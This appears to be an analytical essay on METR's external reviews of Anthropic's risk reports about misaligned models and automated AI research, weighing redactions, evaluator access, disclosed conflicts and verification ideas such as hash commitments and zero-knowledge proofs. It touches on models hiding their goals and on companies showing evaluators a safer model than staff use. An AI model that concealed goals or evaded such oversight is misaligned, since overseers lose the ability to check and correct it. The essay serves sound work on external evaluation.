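| | October 20 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could misaligned models cause a catastrophe? | Could automated research cause one, and had Anthropic crossed its threshold? |
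| Material | The internal version of the report | The private report, about 15 interviews, extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's control | Veto and redaction, neither used | Redaction of non-public information, used heavily in the accompanying assessment |
| METR's view of the risk in July | Low, as a best guess | Low |
| Main disagreement | The evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment | The threshold may already have been crossed |

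Better access may not explain why METR reached a firmer verdict in November, because the two reviews covered different questions, and research speed is much easier to measure than misalignment. Anthropic's threshold for research speed includes a number, and the company already tracks scores that bear on it. Misalignment has no comparable scale. METR might have spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's misalignment evidence and still been unsure, because nobody has a settled way to test for goals that a model hides.

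A controlled comparison would have two teams review the same section of a report. One would get only the internal version, and the other would also get interviews and data. Each would record its verdict before talking to the other. METR's reviews of Anthropic's two reports on automated research come a little closer to this, since both reports covered the same subject. In May, METR had the report, some additional nonpublic material and its own test results. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. The models had changed by November, however, so comparing these reviews isn't a fair test either.

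The access made some difference. In both reviews, the unredacted report led METR to a less favourable view than the public text would have, and METR needed only that report to discover how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. The interviews and data then allowed METR to make its own estimate, include unreleased models and rule out compute as the cause. Sharing the unredacted report takes a company almost no staff time, so there is little excuse for withholding it from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

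### What readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November publications. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. In October 2025, by contrast, only one group of redactions had mattered to METR's assessment.

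METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The missing items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

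The gap matters most for predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Both Mowshowitz and Cotra point out that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts extremely powerful AI less than a year away. The credibility of that extrapolation depends heavily on the bottlenecks, and readers have METR's conclusion about them without the supporting details.

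The redactions may matter less for the headline estimate. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 and METR's overall judgement is about 2, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed the central figure much. METR may have relied on it more to conclude that the benchmark figure was meaningful, or that AI was the main cause, but readers can't tell which.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would increase the danger. The same reason also suits the company commercially. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive as well as useful to other laboratories. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa notes that METR reported Anthropic's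 reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another competent group could have read the same records and reached a different number.

METR disclosed several things that could have influenced its judgement, which readers have to trust. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies. Halfway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.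 Outsiders would not have known about this without METR's disclosure, and the check might have been embarrassing or merely inconvenient.

### Access is not evidence

By September, the leading companies had promised to give outside evaluators access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results of that access useful. The distinction in its title is a good one, because an evaluator with access may look at the wrong records, misread the right ones, or be unable to publish what it found. The company can then truthfully say that it gave an outsider access, even though the public has learned little or nothing about the risk.

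In the November assessment, METR overcame the first of these obstacles by asking a precise question and finding records relevant to it. Misreading is harder to rule out when the records allow several interpretations. Anthropic's redactions created the third obstacle.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes a standard for evaluators to aim for. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so the world first needs much more concrete evidence. She says evaluators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them, and should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders would then still have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

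She gives three reasons. Companies rarely share details privately with their competitors, so they learn what works elsewhere mainly through publication. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could join the discussion of safety standards. And other experts could see which evaluators are competent, making it harder for a company to pick a friendly one.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack did well by this standard. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short, and the evaluator could do little about it. Meeting her standard requires companies to accept that some information will reach their competitors.

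### What could replace some of the trust

Interpreting the evidence was difficult in November. Having several evaluators examine the same evidence would help, especially if each group wrote down its estimate before hearing the others'. METR could do part of this alone by publishing the spread of estimates within its own team. But more evaluators would not help if the records were wrong. Four groups relying on the same incorrect benchmark scores would probably agree, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible. The evaluators would also all depend on the company for access.

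Published methods let readers look for errors in the reasoning. Because METR reported how its result varied with the assumptions about task difficulty, anyone can see that the figure of 1.9 depends heavily on them. An outside statistician could apply the same two-line fit to Epoch AI's public data. This would be only an indirect check, since few models have both internal and public scores and the two scales are not directly comparable, but a large difference between the results would need explaining.

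When redactions are disclosed, readers know where evidence is missing but not whether it supports the report's conclusions. An evaluator could also give two verdicts, one based only on the published evidence and one based on everything it saw. The difference would show how much the public was taking on trust. METR had done something similar in May, when it judged Anthropic's evidence separately from everything else it knew. A single number or rating reveals very little about the withheld evidence, though a company might still object that the second verdict reveals something.

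Cryptography could remove the need to trust a developer on one narrow point, whether a particular model produced a particular output. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and in practice the developer could not find different weights that match it. The developer can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each output, which lets anyone verify mathematically, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produced it. This would stop a company from giving evaluators a safer model than the one its staff use, provided the outputs staff receive came with proofs too. Producing such proofs for large models has taken far more computation than running the models.

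They would have helped little with METR's November estimate. A proof could confirm that an unreleased model gave the answers behind a benchmark score, but it could not show when employees started using the model, whether the company had left out other scores, or how much of the acceleration came from AI.

A commitment without the proof would be more useful here. METR could compute a hash of the redacted evidence, with some random text added so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish the hash with its report. When the evidence no longer helped competitors, Anthropic could release it, and anyone could confirm that it was what METR had seen. Anthropic could publish an unreleased model's scores on the day it released the model, when outsiders could also test the model themselves. For a model that Anthropic does not plan to release, such as Model 2, it would have to agree to a date in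 advance.
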